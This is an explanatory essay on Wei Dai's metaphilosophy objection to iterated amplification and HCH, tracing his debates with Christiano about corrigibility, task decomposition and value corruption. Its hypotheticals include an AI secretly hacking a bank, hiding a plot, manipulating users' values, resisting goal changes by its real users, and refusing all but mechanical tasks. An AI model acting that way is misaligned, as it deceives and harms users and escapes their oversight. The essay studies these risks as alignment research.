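# Wei Dai's metaphilosophy objection to iterated amplification and HCH

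## How amplification and HCH work, and Wei Dai's first doubts

Iterated amplification (IDA) is a proposal for training very capable AI systems while keeping them under human control. A person answers questions with the help of AI assistants, engineers train a new model on the answers, and copies of the new model become the person's assistants in the next round. Paul Christiano developed the proposal, and Wei Dai has argued with him since at least 2016 about its weak point, which is philosophy. Everything the final system does derives from one person's judgments, but people make philosophical mistakes, often without noticing, and cannot say what separates good philosophical reasoning from bad.

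Christiano finished a doctorate in learning theory in 2017 and later ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI. When Filan (2021) interviewed him, he was a researcher at the Alignment Research Center. Dai is a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography and cryptocurrency. According to Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, he has also contributed to AI safety and decision theory for many years.

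### Amplification, distillation and the tree

Iterated amplification starts with a person who answers a set of questions without help from AI. Engineers then train a model, A0, to answer as she would. A0 is fast and inexpensive to run, but probably a little worse than she is. In the next step, called amplification, she gets a harder question and several copies of A0. She splits the question into smaller ones, gives those to the copies, and uses their replies to write an answer that neither she nor A0 could have produced alone.

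It is also slow, since every answer takes her time and several runs of the model. So the engineers collect many such answers and train a second model, A1, to produce them directly, a step called distillation. She then works with copies of A1, the engineers train A2 on the results, and the cycle repeats. She is called the overseer because the training relies on her judgments.

In Chi Nguyen's summary, *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* (2020), amplification raises a system's ability from X to X + a, and distillation then lowers it to X + a − d. A round is worth running only if a is larger than d. Christiano, who commented on part of Nguyen's draft, wanted the result to be as capable as anything developers could train by ordinary deep learning, because if the safe method yields weaker systems, somebody will use the unsafe one.

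HCH, a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH", is what this process would approach if distillation lost nothing. A person answers a question and may consult assistants, each a copy of the same person who may consult further copies, and so on without end. A0 corresponds to the person alone, A1 to the person with one layer of copies, and A10 to a tree ten layers deep. Nobody could build the endless version, but it is useful for asking whether the result would deserve trust if the training went perfectly, because better engineering will not remove a flaw in HCH itself.

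Some numbers help. Suppose each person has 15 minutes and asks four sub-questions, and the tree stops ten levels below the top. The number of consultations is

1 + 4 + 16 + … + 4¹⁰ = (4¹¹ − 1) / 3 = 1,398,101.

At 15 minutes each, that comes to about 40 years of continuous thought. Three quarters of it happens on the bottom level, where 1,048,576 copies have to answer without asking anyone. An eleventh level would bring the total to about 160 years. If the copies on each level work at the same time, the ten-level tree can finish in under three hours.

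Yet no participant ever thinks for longer than 15 minutes. Forty years of thinking done this way differs from forty years of one philosopher's life, in which she might consider a doubt for a month and then change her mind.

An invented example is the question of whether insects matter morally. The person at the top spends a few minutes on it and asks four subquestions. What must a creature have for its interests to count? What is the evidence that insects feel pain? How should one act while unsure? What might be wrong with putting the question this way?

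One level down, a copy of her receives only the question of what a creature must have to deserve weight. She splits it again, and one of her sub-questions is whether the capacity to suffer is enough by itself. A copy two levels down spends her 15 minutes on that sub-question and answers yes, because pain is bad whoever feels it. The copy above her combines this with three other replies and reports that suffering is the test. At the top, the original person combines that report with the reply that the evidence for insect pain is mixed, and concludes that insects probably deserve some weight.

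The copy who reviewed the evidence on pain never learned that the answer would depend on it. The copy who wrote that suffering is enough never heard about insects, so she couldn't notice that her principle had led to an odd conclusion. In 2018, Dai and Christiano argued about whether philosophical skill survives when a question is divided up this way, especially under stricter limits on what each overseer sees.

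### Why safety might carry over

Christiano wants IDA to produce intent alignment, which is a narrower goal than safe AI in general. An AI is intent-aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants, whether or not it succeeds. In Nguyen's example, an AI has to paint a wall for a user who wants it blue. An intent-aligned AI tries to paint the wall whatever colour the user wants, and it is still aligned if it guesses the colour wrong. Nguyen wrote in a draft that IDA tries to rule out catastrophic mistakes, but Christiano corrected him, saying that it aims only to rule out catastrophes the AI brings about intentionally. A philosophical error is usually an honest mistake, so Christiano can grant much of what Dai says about such errors and still hold that IDA does the job he designed it for.

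The hope that alignment survives every round rests on an argument like a proof by induction. The first model imitates a well-meaning person on easy questions. If the assistants in one round are all trying to help, then the person and her assistants together are trying to help too, and so is the next model if distillation copies them faithfully. But the copying might be imperfect, so each round could change the system's values slightly, and these changes could add up.

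In his June 2017 essay *Corrigibility*, Christiano answered that the induction should preserve a more robust property, corrigibility. He calls an AI corrigible if it helps its users find and correct its mistakes, keeps them informed and leaves them in effective control. An AI that had a somewhat wrong picture of what its overseer wants, and simply pursued it, would build successors with the same error. A corrigible AI can work out, even from the wrong picture, that the overseer would prefer it to have a more accurate one, so its successors should be closer to what she wants. Christiano called this a "broad basin of attraction". Builders need only start somewhere inside the basin, and he said explicitly that they need not build an agent that shares humanity's exact values or philosophical views.

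He thought the basin was easy to reach because a model does not need a refined understanding of people to predict that they object to being lied to, or that someone who presses the off button wants the machine off. Smarter models should predict such things better. He acknowledged that the argument was informal, that some small changes to a mind would move it out of the basin, and that corrigibility learned from data can fail on cases unlike the data.

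Eliezer Yudkowsky, an earlier writer on AI risk, had asked for a principle simple enough for people to formalise and check, since a smarter AI might reinterpret a learned principle in some extreme way. Christiano disagreed because he expected corrigibility to shape how the system reasons rather than serve as a rule it consults.

The basin argument works best where the overseer can recognise an error once somebody points it out, which is harder in philosophy. If the overseer is wrongly sure that only creatures with language matter morally, a perfectly corrigible AI can show her every step of its reasoning about insects, and she will still approve the wrong step.

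### Metaphilosophy, and three forms of the objection

Metaphilosophy is the study of what philosophical reasoning is and what makes it correct. Logicians can write down what counts as a mathematical proof, and a computer can check one line by line, but nobody can do the same for an argument about the moral standing of insects. People still seem to make progress with such arguments, so they must have some metaphilosophical competence, an ability to tell good philosophical reasoning from bad and to know when a question is beyond them. They can't state the rules they follow, much as native speakers can't state the rules of their grammar.

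Dai made his objection across many comments and posts. The division below into separate forms is not his, but it is useful because a reply to one form may not answer the others.

One form of the doubt is that the system inherits the overseer's errors and multiplies them. Voting among copies corrects most random mistakes. If a person gets a step wrong one time in ten, at random, a majority vote of three copies is wrong less than 3 per cent of the time. But voting can't correct a conviction that every copy shares. If the overseer believes that only language users matter, all 1,398,101 participants believe it too, so the vote is unanimous and the answer appears to have 40 years of thought behind it.

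The objection can also be that the system loses the ability to recover from the overseer's mistakes. Someone who dismisses the moral importance of animals at twenty may think differently at forty, after years of argument and unease. A model that reproduces her short answers might reproduce her opinions without whatever would have led her to revise them. On this view, the overseer's present mistakes matter less than whether the system can still correct them, so it could fail even with an unusually wise overseer.

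Or the complaint may be that nobody can check the system's philosophical reasoning. Even if the system reasons well about ethics, developers couldn't establish this without an account of what good philosophical reasoning is, so they would be handing decisions to it on faith. This is the most modest form of the objection, since it doesn't predict failure. It is also the hardest to answer with a better overseer or a deeper tree.

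### The exchanges before 2018

A similar argument took place in September 2016 about cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a different proposal in which an AI infers what a person wants from what the person does. Armstrong (2016), in *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*, wrote that such an AI would have to do moral philosophy as a human would, and do it well, although nobody can define what "as a human would" means. Dai replied in the comments that hardly anyone outside a few groups discussed this part of the problem. He added that one could instead aim for a mix of people and AIs that preserves humanity's collective ability to discover its values eventually, but that looked no easier to him.

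A commenter who had worked on inverse reinforcement learning suggested that AI assistants would help with essentially every task, including moral philosophy. Dai doubted this, arguing that computers had helped most, or earliest, with the activities people understood best in computational or mathematical terms, such as scientific calculation, mathematical proof and chess. He expected moral philosophy to be among the last to benefit, since people find it hard to explain what they are doing when they try to work out their values, or how they would recognise a right answer. A scheme that amplifies a person would then have to build a competitive system around someone who does not know what her values are or how to find out. Worse, she might think she knows her values and be wrong, which he suspected was true of most people.

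Christiano replied in the same thread, asking whether "technology outpacing philosophy" might be a problem separate from the rest of AI risk. He rejected the older view that people must settle a wide range of philosophical questions before building AI because the AI would lock the answers in. He granted that AI might speed up technology more than philosophy, though he thought Dai overestimated the difference. He tentatively expected philosophical error to cause only a modest loss "over the next subjective century". He was much more confident that metaphilosophy and the control of AI are separate problems, and that worry about the former should not much reduce his enthusiasm for his own approach. Dai did not press him to drop that approach, and said he knew of no other that would be a more productive use of Christiano's time.

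In another early exchange, the two argued about act-based agents, AIs that do what the overseer currently wants and have no long-term goal of their own. Dai agreed that such agents need fewer philosophical answers in advance. But he worried that they would lose out to fully autonomous AIs, because dependence on humans would slow them down in some crucial area such as warfare or self-improvement. He also asked how long they would let people put off the hard questions, which people would have to understand at some point.

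Christiano replied that people need to solve such questions when a decision depends directly on them and a mistake would be really bad, such as a choice that hinges on a tiny probability of an enormous payoff. He saw no serious candidates for such a decision coming soon, and guessed that humanity would get to do many centuries' worth of thinking before facing one. Dai offered nuclear arsenals as a counterexample, since people may have built them partly because they were wrong about how much distant strangers and future generations matter. Christiano thought better philosophy would have reduced the danger from nuclear weapons only very slightly, and far less than greater peace and stability would have.

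He did not claim that the reprieve would last forever. He roughly guessed that two hundred subjective years might mean five to ten doublings of the economy, making it between 32 and about 1,000 times larger. He accepted that technological change on that scale could eventually make philosophical error catastrophic.

Christiano's two centuries were subjective time, the amount of thinking done, which fast AIs could fit into a few calendar years. If AI accelerates philosophy about as much as engineering, a great deal of philosophy gets done before the dangerous choices come up. If Dai is right about which activities benefit first, two centuries' worth of technology could arrive with only a few years' worth of philosophy, and Christiano's reprieve mostly disappears. Neither had much evidence. Dai was extrapolating from a handful of examples, and Christiano called his own estimates wild guesses.

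Dai put the verification form of the objection most directly to a commenter who hoped that people could make a positive case for the safety of schemes like Christiano's, beyond failing to find more ways to break them. Any system that reasons about values can encounter philosophical arguments, some of which may change its values. Dai said that one has to understand metaphilosophy deeply to conclude rigorously that the system will handle such arguments correctly. He found this intuitively obvious but did not completely rule out some counterintuitive way around it.

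The claim is strong, and Christiano tries to get around the problem with his basin argument. He aims to show that errors get corrected, without first defining correct philosophy. But the argument doesn't account for errors that the overseer shares with the system, or for arguments that persuade both of them.

Dai was hardly more hopeful about his own alternative, which he called a long shot. He wanted an AI that could correct its own philosophical errors, as humans can. Ideally, people would first understand how they reason about philosophy and how they ought to. If time was short, they might have to settle for teaching the AI from examples of human philosophical reasoning.

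The commenter then asked which AI architecture would best let people use metaphilosophical insights to keep a system's values from drifting. Dai replied that this depended on the form the knowledge took, and he could think of only two forms, neither very plausible. The first was a set of instructions that people, or models of people, could follow to process philosophical arguments safely, but natural language is imprecise and humans are "full of unknown security holes". The second was a set of algorithms for reasoning about philosophy in a formal language, with a method for translating ordinary arguments into it. This seemed very far from anything anyone knew, and it ran against the trend towards deep learning. He thought a solution might require future insights whose form he could not foresee, or a long stretch of time free from arms-race pressure.

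Dai also worried that Christiano's approach looked more promising than the work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an older group with a more mathematical programme, only because it was newer and fewer people had criticised it. He estimated that it had received at most a tenth as much online discussion. Several people, some of them at MIRI, had apparently examined it without writing down their criticisms.

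## 2018: whether philosophical skill survives when tasks are split up

In 2018 Dai wrote up his own criticism of a change that Christiano had made to the scheme in October 2016. Earlier in 2016, Dai had described the assistant as something like a person with a day to think, and Christiano had not objected. But something such a person read during that day might mislead or manipulate her, and a model trained on her answers would learn the resulting faults. So Christiano proposed to restrict what each copy of the overseer sees by breaking up a task until every piece was small and familiar enough to be safe.

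He knew that this restriction would leave the overseer "impoverished", in his word, and able to respond only to the billion most common queries. There are about eight billion strings of seven letters, far more than she could respond to, so she could never read an unfamiliar paragraph. She would instead work on short messages containing labels that stand for other messages, and she could ask about those without reading them in full.

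### The translation analogy

Dai (2018), in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, compared the overseer to a translator. Most of what an expert translator knows is stored in the connections in her brain. She can't write it down, and she can use it only by reading a sentence in context. If she gets only a single word, or a question about the grammar of one phrase, she can't use most of her skill.

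Dai thought the same was true of helping someone. When he tried to observe himself being corrigible, he found that he was building a picture of the user from everything he knew about people and using it to interpret the request. Then he weighed the request against the user's morals and the need to keep the user in control. He could explain very little of this. An overseer who saw only fragments would take requests too literally and not notice when they were ambiguous. In his example, a user asks an AI to make some money, and it secretly hacks into a bank because it doesn't know that the user would object.

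Philosophical skill is probably at least as likely as translation skill to be lost when tasks are split up. People often sense that an argument has gone wrong before they can name the faulty step, and they may sense it only because they can see where the argument leads.

Dai considered whether a large enough tree could learn what it lacks from books, recordings and conversations with people outside it. He objected that if the small pieces contribute only literal-minded clerical work, ordinary machine learning could learn from the same material directly. He added that outsiders are as easy to corrupt as the overseer, so the AI would again have to choose between asking large questions that might harm them and small ones that miss most of what they know. He concluded that corrigibility can't be learned safely, or at least that he couldn't see how.

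Christiano answered by sketching how a tree of restricted overseers would translate a sentence. One copy of the overseer divides the sentence in two at every possible point and, for each division, asks other copies what the halves could mean, then what the combination could mean and how plausible that is. Further down, copies search databases for similar constructions or work out the surprising consequences of a reading. Dai had supplied a subtly ambiguous sentence about undisciplined children who couldn't sit still for more than a few seconds at a time. Christiano sketched how the tree would reach one reading, and granted that the other would need a much deeper tree and perhaps a very large database search. He was confident in the approach because he had found it very hard to get stuck in a game where one player names a task that seems hard to split and the other splits it.

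Dai then asked what would happen if the overseer lacked a concept such as implicature, the linguists' term for what a speaker conveys without stating it. William Saunders, another participant in the thread, suggested running several versions of a query in parallel, with different approaches or random seeds. Dai replied that the whole field of linguistics might be wrong about something, in which case every overseer would make the same mistake. Saunders agreed that simple randomness would not fix that.

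A little arithmetic shows how much depends on this. Suppose 101 judges are each right 60 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently. The chance that a majority is right is

Σ (k = 51 to 101) C(101, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.98.

If the judges are copies who all make the same mistakes, the majority is right 60 per cent of the time, no better than one of them alone. Real copies would fall between this case and complete independence. Suppose they all hold the same mistaken view on a fifth of the questions, and on the rest each is right 75 per cent of the time, independently. Each copy is still right 60 per cent of the time overall, but adding more copies cannot raise the majority's accuracy above 80 per cent.

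Christiano expected the system to add each failure to a store of experience and draw on that store in later decisions, rather than trace each mistake back through the tree. This is plausible for translation, because customers send back bad sentences. It is less plausible for questions like the moral standing of insects, because nobody sends back a bad answer with a correction that everyone accepts.

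### Short-run and long-run risks

The discussion then turned from language to values. Christiano did not think the overseer needed a theory of value. She would improvise a picture of what the user cares about and what might change the user's mind, and the system would refine it over time, much as people do. Dai thought this could fail in the short run and, independently, in the long run.

In the short run, the system would lack people's prior knowledge of human values, which is partly inherited and partly learned over a lifetime. It would also lack the brain's own method of learning values, which nobody understands. The AI might therefore be much worse than a human assistant at learning what its user wants.

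In the long run the system would have to improve on its improvised methods, and to do that it would have to do philosophy as well as people do. If people do philosophy partly through learning that they can't articulate and that machine learning doesn't capture, the AI would be worse than they are at fixing its own approach to values. Dai insisted that one can't extrapolate from the short run to the long run. A system might serve its users well for years and then go wrong when it tried to rebuild its methods from first principles. Christiano saw no particular qualitative difference between the two periods.

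He also denied that anyone had to rely on IDA for the long-run problem. It was "free to admit ignorance or delegate to a different process". He was willing to say openly that moral progress might slow relative to other kinds of progress because people could not automate it. He wanted an AI that could discuss this risk coherently with people and act reasonably given its limited abilities.

Dai answered that the AI would already need metaphilosophical competence to realise that it should admit ignorance, or to know which process to trust. If the AI lacked that competence, the user would need enough of it to overrule the AI. An overseer who has improvised a method without a theory behind it also has no obvious way to tell where the method stops working.

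Christiano accepted that recognising one's own errors may be hard, but he saw no reason to predict a simple systematic error such as overconfidence. He argued that an AI that behaves reasonably in the short run must already be sophisticated enough to avoid catastrophic overconfidence, so he was not very worried about what came later. Dai was thinking of other failures, in which the AI, without realising it, might gradually make its methods worse, improve them too slowly compared with the rest of its knowledge, or settle on the wrong ones.

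Christiano's reply works well for questions that look hard, because someone who knows no medicine can still tell that she needs a doctor. The reply works less well for an overseer who has no doubts about insects and would have trouble saying which experts to delegate the question to.

Christiano also asked why this risk deserved special treatment. He argued that if every human ability that might not carry over to machines counts as a separate risk, there are thousands of such risks. His examples of these abilities were negotiating treaties, governing, anticipating problems five years ahead and solving AI alignment itself.

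Dai replied that one should count the substitutes for human abilities rather than the abilities themselves. An AI doesn't need human skill at making laws if it can predict the effects of different laws and choose the best. It could also learn from historical data or use philosophical reasoning. But choosing the best law requires knowing what is good, and philosophical reasoning requires knowing how to reason well about philosophy. So value learning and metaphilosophy each need their own substitute, and most of the other substitutes depend on them. Dai warned that these thoughts were new and might be wrong.

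Christiano objected that people use many rules of thumb in each of these fields, and that an AI without them would do worse or take longer, even if it could eventually rediscover them. Dai expected it to rediscover many of them quickly. There was no evolutionary pressure for people to be especially good at writing laws for large societies, for example, though deal-making might be an exception. He also argued that a bad method of learning values might never converge on the right one. If he is right, failure in philosophy would do more damage than failure in most other fields, but that doesn't make failure in philosophy more likely.

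### A core that grows

Christiano mainly hoped to find a small core of reasoning from which amplification could build everything else. As the core grew, it had to avoid ever optimising in ways that undermined the user's control. It also had to become more competent, including at modelling the user and detecting ambiguities. He was not optimistic about finding a core that was good at those things from the start.

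This surprised Dai, who had taken corrigibility to require nearly human skill at both. He wrote that he had seriously misunderstood the term, and he added a note to the top of *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* to warn readers. Christiano called the post a reasonable response to what he had published, and a "reasonable but not decisive objection" to his current best guess. He considered the bank hack a failure of competence, which would be incorrigible only if the AI hid the hack because it knew the user would otherwise correct it. In his view, an honest mistake of that size should leave the system inside the basin of attraction, where it can still improve.

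Dai asked what use the system would be before the core had grown a great deal. Until then, it would either refuse everything except mechanical tasks or keep making mistakes like the bank hack, and he doubted most people would call that aligned. Christiano granted that even the right core would leave important questions unanswered, such as whether people can avoid value drift while they deliberate.

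The two also discussed the basin in the comments on another post from that April. In *The limits of corrigibility*, Armstrong (2018) argued that an AI with enough power over its user's opinions can't be corrigible in any strong sense unless it works out what the user really values. Dai gave an example that involves no deceit. An AI truthfully tells its user that, according to its best understanding of moral philosophy, he should probably value something he doesn't value now, and it offers to explain the arguments for and against. But the AI gives some types of argument too much weight, and it presents the arguments as clearly as it can, which makes them very convincing. The user can question it for as long as he likes, get honest answers and still end up with the wrong value.

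Christiano said that after that conversation the AI should be corrigible to the current user, not the user as he was before, since otherwise there is no basin. Dai pointed out that the AI can then move the basin, and nothing pulls the user back to where he started. Christiano accepted this. His goal was an AI that influences its user's values only in the way the user wants, so that the user is no worse off than if he had reflected in the normal way. Christiano added that people who have to answer a moral question quickly may get it wrong with or without AI. Dai feared that small errors about how a user wants his values to change could compound. He also said that many users have only a vague idea of how they want their values to change, so the AI's own tendencies would largely determine how they change.

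### Trained overseers and human transistors

Saunders instead proposed making up for what is lost when tasks are split by preparing the overseer beforehand. She has little time to answer each query, but her preparation could take much longer. AI researchers could spend a long time working out how requests go wrong when people split them up, and write a manual with a checklist. They could also train her in safety and test her with difficult queries meant to trip her up before letting her start. The question would then be whether a community of researchers could teach someone to find an ambiguity with the help of her assistants. He agreed that this seemed hard, and wanted to see experiments such as those of Ought, an organisation studying how to divide up questions.

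Dai thought this was as hard as writing a computer program that models people and reliably detects errors in its own model. The overseer can't apply her intuitive understanding of people to fragments of a task, so she would be following someone else's instructions step by step. Dai called people working this way "human transistors" and asked why not just run the algorithm on a computer.

Saunders answered that instructing a person is much easier than writing a formal algorithm. Preparing someone to judge what a word could mean in a sentence, for example, takes far less effort than producing a dictionary. Dai objected that dictionaries already exist. Christiano gave two other reasons. Even on small inputs, people are far more flexible than anything a programmer could write by hand. More importantly, somebody might find an algorithm that works but is far too slow, and the cycle of amplification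 and distillation could turn it into something fast enough to compete with ordinary AI. Dai pointed out that this would not require a human overseer, and Christiano did not dispute it. He put the chance that IDA would work this way, if it worked at all, at about 50 per cent.

If the overseer only executes an algorithm, somebody has to supply an algorithm for philosophical reasoning, or for recognising when to leave philosophy to others, and nobody knows how to write either. Christiano seems to have seen this, as he said he would be much more supportive of MIRI's work if he thought it was making good progress towards an algorithm that IDA could approximate. But he considered most of MIRI's topics, such as decision theory, the wrong way to attack the problem, and thought a successful system should be doing "something more like" metaphilosophy and deference. So in about half of the futures in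 which his scheme succeeds, by his own estimate, it may need some of the work that Dai wanted.

### One person's thinking multiplied by 10¹⁵

Splitting a task up might lose philosophical skill, but that loss matters only if the overseer has enough skill to begin with. Alex Zhu, who also took part in these discussions, asked readers to ignore the splitting and imagine multiplying one person's thinking by 10¹⁵, which would turn one minute of thought into about 1.9 billion years. In HCH, if every copy asks four sub-questions, the tree would pass 10¹⁵ consultations at the 25th level below the top.

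Zhu guessed that fewer than 100 living people would have a better than even chance of avoiding irreversible catastrophes after such a change. He would not have been surprised if the number were below ten, or zero, and he held all of these views weakly. He feared that most people would fall into an "epistemic pit", a set of false beliefs that they could no longer reason their way out of. If a religious leader received the power, he thought the whole world would more likely than not stay religious forever.

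One commenter could not make sense of such a low number. The commenter suggested that humanity's present course may be fairly safe, because good ideas tend to win arguments or because each generation starts with less baggage than the one before. In that case, a person given the power would not need great philosophical skill, only the restraint to leave that course alone, and the commenter thought that more than 1 per cent of people would do so. They would also make easy improvements, such as preventing nuclear war. If the present course is not safe, the commenter found it odd to want humanity to make philosophical progress before anyone receives the power, since the amplified person could make that progress herself. Zhu replied that he would not trust her to make it unless she started from a strong enough base.

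One per cent of the world's population in 2018 was about 76 million people, compared with Zhu's figure of 100. Most of the gap arises because the commenter imagined many people declining to use most of their power, while Zhu imagined them continuing to think and reaching wrong conclusions. Another reader expected around 90 per cent of adults to achieve their goals if they somehow stayed sane, but added that the goal might be an eternal authoritarian regime. Another thought the number depended on details, such as whether the person first heard a five-minute lecture on the danger of fixing one's values too early, though Zhu doubted that a lecture would help.

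None of these numbers is based on data. The commenter's argument shows that modesty can replace philosophical skill to some extent, and it fits Christiano's wish for an AI that admits ignorance. But in HCH, modesty protects the tree only if every copy, not just the person at the top, is modest about the right things. That includes copies who see too little of the question to know that it is dangerous.

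### Whether a philosophical mistake is an alignment failure

Dai and Christiano spent much of the thread on what to call such mistakes. Their example was mindcrime, in which an AI runs simulations so detailed that the simulated minds can suffer. Dai asked whether an AI would violate alignment if it did this on a huge scale because it never realised that its user would be horrified. Christiano said no, since the AI is trying to do what the user wants and makes a moral error. An AI that plots to kill everyone is different, because it knows that the user doesn't want this and hides the plan for that reason.

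Christiano was applying his narrow definition of alignment, which he set out in an essay that April and reposted in November. This definition allows an aligned AI to make moral and psychological errors, and even to build an unaligned AI by mistake.

Some of the disagreement was purely verbal. Dai objected that because MIRI used "alignment" for the whole problem of getting good outcomes from advanced AI, people who heard Christiano claim progress on alignment would think he was promising much more than he was. He worried that this could lead to serious policy errors. In the comments on the essay, he said he would be content with "beneficial AI" for the whole problem and "alignment" for Christiano's part if everyone switched. Christiano eventually settled on "intent alignment", which removes most of the ambiguity. Both men would regard the mindcrime as a disaster whichever terms they used.

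Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, defended the definition as a useful way to divide the work. Researchers would first make an AI that tries to help (motivation) and then make it good at helping (competence). He thought motivation was the urgent part, since a well-meaning AI could make mistakes but was much less likely to cause human extinction. People also know what it means for one person to sincerely try to help another, whereas nobody can write down exactly what anyone wants.

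Dai agreed with much of this but not with the claim about urgency. He objected that it made problems he considered crucial, such as helping people to understand their own values, look less important by classing them as problems of competence. He also doubted that motivation and competence can be cleanly separated. In one example, a perfect imitation of a well-meaning person can consult a superintelligent oracle. She asks an unsafe question out of ignorance, and the oracle starts working towards something terrible. Shah said that the imitation was well motivated but incompetent, and that the system as a whole had no single motivation. Christiano said that the person and the oracle together are not aligned in situations where she would ask such questions. If so, her lack of understanding can make an aligned system unaligned, and better motivation would not have prevented it.

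Christiano and Zhu disagreed about how often to expect errors of this kind. Christiano gave examples of hard choices, such as whether to give in to someone who credibly threatens to blow up the world, or whether to accept a binding compromise with a rival AI. He said these were not alignment problems, because people would face them whether or not they built AI. Zhu had counted all of them as alignment failures and expected a well-meaning AI to make some such mistake by default. Christiano replied that it takes little philosophy to notice that a permanently binding agreement is a big deal, even if it takes great sophistication to tell which agreements are good. He felt Zhu was picturing an AI that was very smart in some ways and "implausibly dumb in others". Dai asked why that was implausible, since amplification might need many more rounds to reach human level in some fields than in others.

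In the exchange under Armstrong's post, Dai said he wanted an AI as competent in philosophy as in science, technology and persuasion, not one that never makes moral errors. Christiano agreed that AI might be relatively better at tasks with rapid feedback and considered this an important general problem. But he ranked moral and philosophical competence well below alignment.

Later that year Christiano and Dai put rough numbers on their priorities. Christiano saw more than a one-in-three chance of clearly superhuman AI within 20 subjective years, and thought that in those cases misalignment would destroy perhaps 20 per cent of the future's value, an expected loss of roughly 0.3 per cent a year. He guessed that work on how society's values change was about ten times less cost-effective than work on alignment. Dai put the risk that well-motivated AI would corrupt human values above 20 per cent,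 given superhuman AI in that period, and thought it comparable to the risk from badly motivated AI. He counted about 20 full-time researchers on motivation and none on the corruption of values. His own estimate implied that the field needed closer to 20 people on the second problem, but he argued that even Christiano's tenfold difference would justify two. Christiano said he would be happy with that ratio.

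## December 2018 to 2019: unsafe overseers and learning philosophy from examples

Dai published *Three AI Safety Related Ideas* on 13 December 2018 and *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* on 16 December. He had earlier argued that an overseer loses skills when she sees only fragments of a task. In these posts, he doubted that she would be safe even if she saw the whole task.

### The safe human at the start of the proof

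A machine learning system often does well on cases like its training data and badly on others, a problem called distributional shift. Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be more reliable in unfamiliar situations. People acquired their moral reactions in a narrow range of situations, and advanced AI could put them in very different ones. He called the resulting failures human safety problems.

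One commenter argued that Dai had it backwards, because reflection is the dangerous part and instinct is the safety check. In the commenter's example, a grand theory of society may call for killing a whole class of people, but people instinctively refuse. Dai replied with a case for which nobody has trained instincts. A player discovers that a computer game has accidentally evolved creatures that seem sentient, and he must decide whether it is acceptable to shut the game down. The answer might depend on whether he saves the game first, whether he ever means to resume it, and whether identical copies are running elsewhere. He can't play safe by leaving the game on forever, since that might waste resources that could do more good. Dai later suggested treating instinct and reflection as checks on each other.

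This matters for IDA because the inductive argument for its safety depends on the unaided person being safe, and on each round of the process keeping a safe system safe. Dai told researchers not to assume that the person is safe. If the person is safe only on familiar questions, even a flawless induction shows only that the system is safe on those questions. It may not show that much, because splitting a familiar question can produce unfamiliar sub-questions.

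Suppose that each sub-question in the ten-level tree, with its 1,398,101 consultations, has a one in 100,000 chance of falling outside D, independently of the others. About 14 copies then face a question on which nobody can vouch for them, and the chance that no copy does is below one in a million. Most of the 14 answers might be harmless, and copies higher up might discard the rest, but the induction doesn't guarantee it. Christiano limited what each copy reads to try to keep every question inside D, but this caused the loss of skill that he and Dai had argued about earlier in the year.

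Shah thought the comparison with machine learning was weaker than it looked. He expected quick moral intuitions to be horribly wrong in new environments, but he argued that people can also reason explicitly and know what they don't know, and that explicit reasoning has worked far outside the conditions in which it evolved. Dai agreed that intuition and explicit reasoning can catch each other's errors. He added that both can err in the same direction, as in motivated reasoning, and that human ingenuity alone had been enough to produce cults and Nazism, which won followers despite both.

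Christiano asked what the comparison added to the fact that people behave badly on some inputs. It had changed Dai's view of how common such inputs are. He used to think of human failures as software bugs that turn up in rare cases. Now he suspected that people behave sensibly only in a small, hard-to-define region of inputs, though nobody had measured that region. Christiano accepted that correct deliberation is hard, and much harder than manipulating someone's values, but he saw only a mild quantitative disagreement about which problems to work on first.

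### Value corruption

An AI that wants to help could still corrupt its user's values. It could give people new powers faster than their moral development can keep up, or entertainment they can't resist. By trying to find out what they most want, it could in effect search for inputs on which their values fail. If they asked for moral arguments, it could produce ones that are wrong but extremely persuasive. Asking permission first doesn't help if the question itself can corrupt them. Dai feared that a cautious AI would be paralysed by such choices and that a bolder one would corrupt its user despite trying not to.

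Other people's AIs might manipulate someone on purpose. A manipulator can easily check whether the target has adopted the desired belief or begun to act in the manipulator's interest, so an AI can learn manipulation by trial and error. A defender has no comparable measure of success, because nobody knows how to distinguish manipulation from useful discussion. The target could cut off all outside contact, but then their moral development would suffer. Someone with simple, fixed values would lose little by doing this, so Dai expected people who are still unsure of their values to be at a disadvantage.

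One reader asked how a person's values could be wrong about anything, when an aligned AI is supposed to match them. Dai had no formal answer. He said that values probably make sense only in a small part of the space of possibilities and are more or less random elsewhere, and that it seems wrong to treat random reactions as what someone really wants and maximise them. The reply is intuitive, but it needs some standard for telling a random reaction from a new insight. The usual candidate is careful reflection, which Dai thought AI might corrupt.

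### The hybrid approach

Dai proposed tying an AI's final goal to idealised humans. His example was a detailed software emulation of a person's brain, living among other emulated people in a familiar and supportive virtual environment. The AI would aim at whatever these people would settle on after full reflection. Simulating this takes too much computing power, so the designers would add a hint that learning from real people serves the goal well enough for now. If the real people later became corrupt, the AI might by then be powerful enough to stop relying on them and plan from the original goal.

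Shah first objected that people who live through a situation are often better judges of it than people who consider it from a safe distance. For example, the journalist Christopher Hitchens thought waterboarding was an acceptable way to interrogate people until he underwent it. Christiano and Dai both answered that idealised humans could choose to have such experiences once they were ready, and Shah withdrew the point. Other difficulties remained, because an emulated person might conclude that he lives in a simulation and change his behaviour, or might look after himself at the expense of his real counterpart.

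The approach also reduces users' control over the AI. Dai wanted the AI to resist any attempt by real humans to change its final goal, since they might become corrupt in ways it couldn't yet detect. It would also resist a user who changed his mind for good reasons. Christiano saw no conflict in principle with his own scheme, because an AI can be corrigible to anyone, including an idealised human, and he answered "Yes" when Dai asked whether IDA could produce such an AI. That AI would accept correction from idealised people who exist only as a definition, and the real user could no longer overrule it.

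### Two roles for humans

Christiano's main reply was that humans play two roles in IDA. They are overseers, who train the system to reason corrigibly because nobody understands such reasoning well enough to program it. This role might disappear if MIRI's research succeeded. Humans are also users, whom the finished AI helps to get what they "really" want.

Christiano accepted that he had to deal with human safety problems in overseers as part of intent alignment. He would train overseers to make fewer errors, but since most errors can't be removed, he would also use overseers in ways that tolerate the ones that remain. Users need separate protection, because no trained expert can replace the person whose wishes the AI is serving. For them, he suggested research on how to deliberate well and what corrupts values, AI that is better at helping people clarify what they want, changes to institutions,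 and more influence for unusually wise people. He thought AI systems would eventually do most of this work, but that a lot of damage could happen before then.

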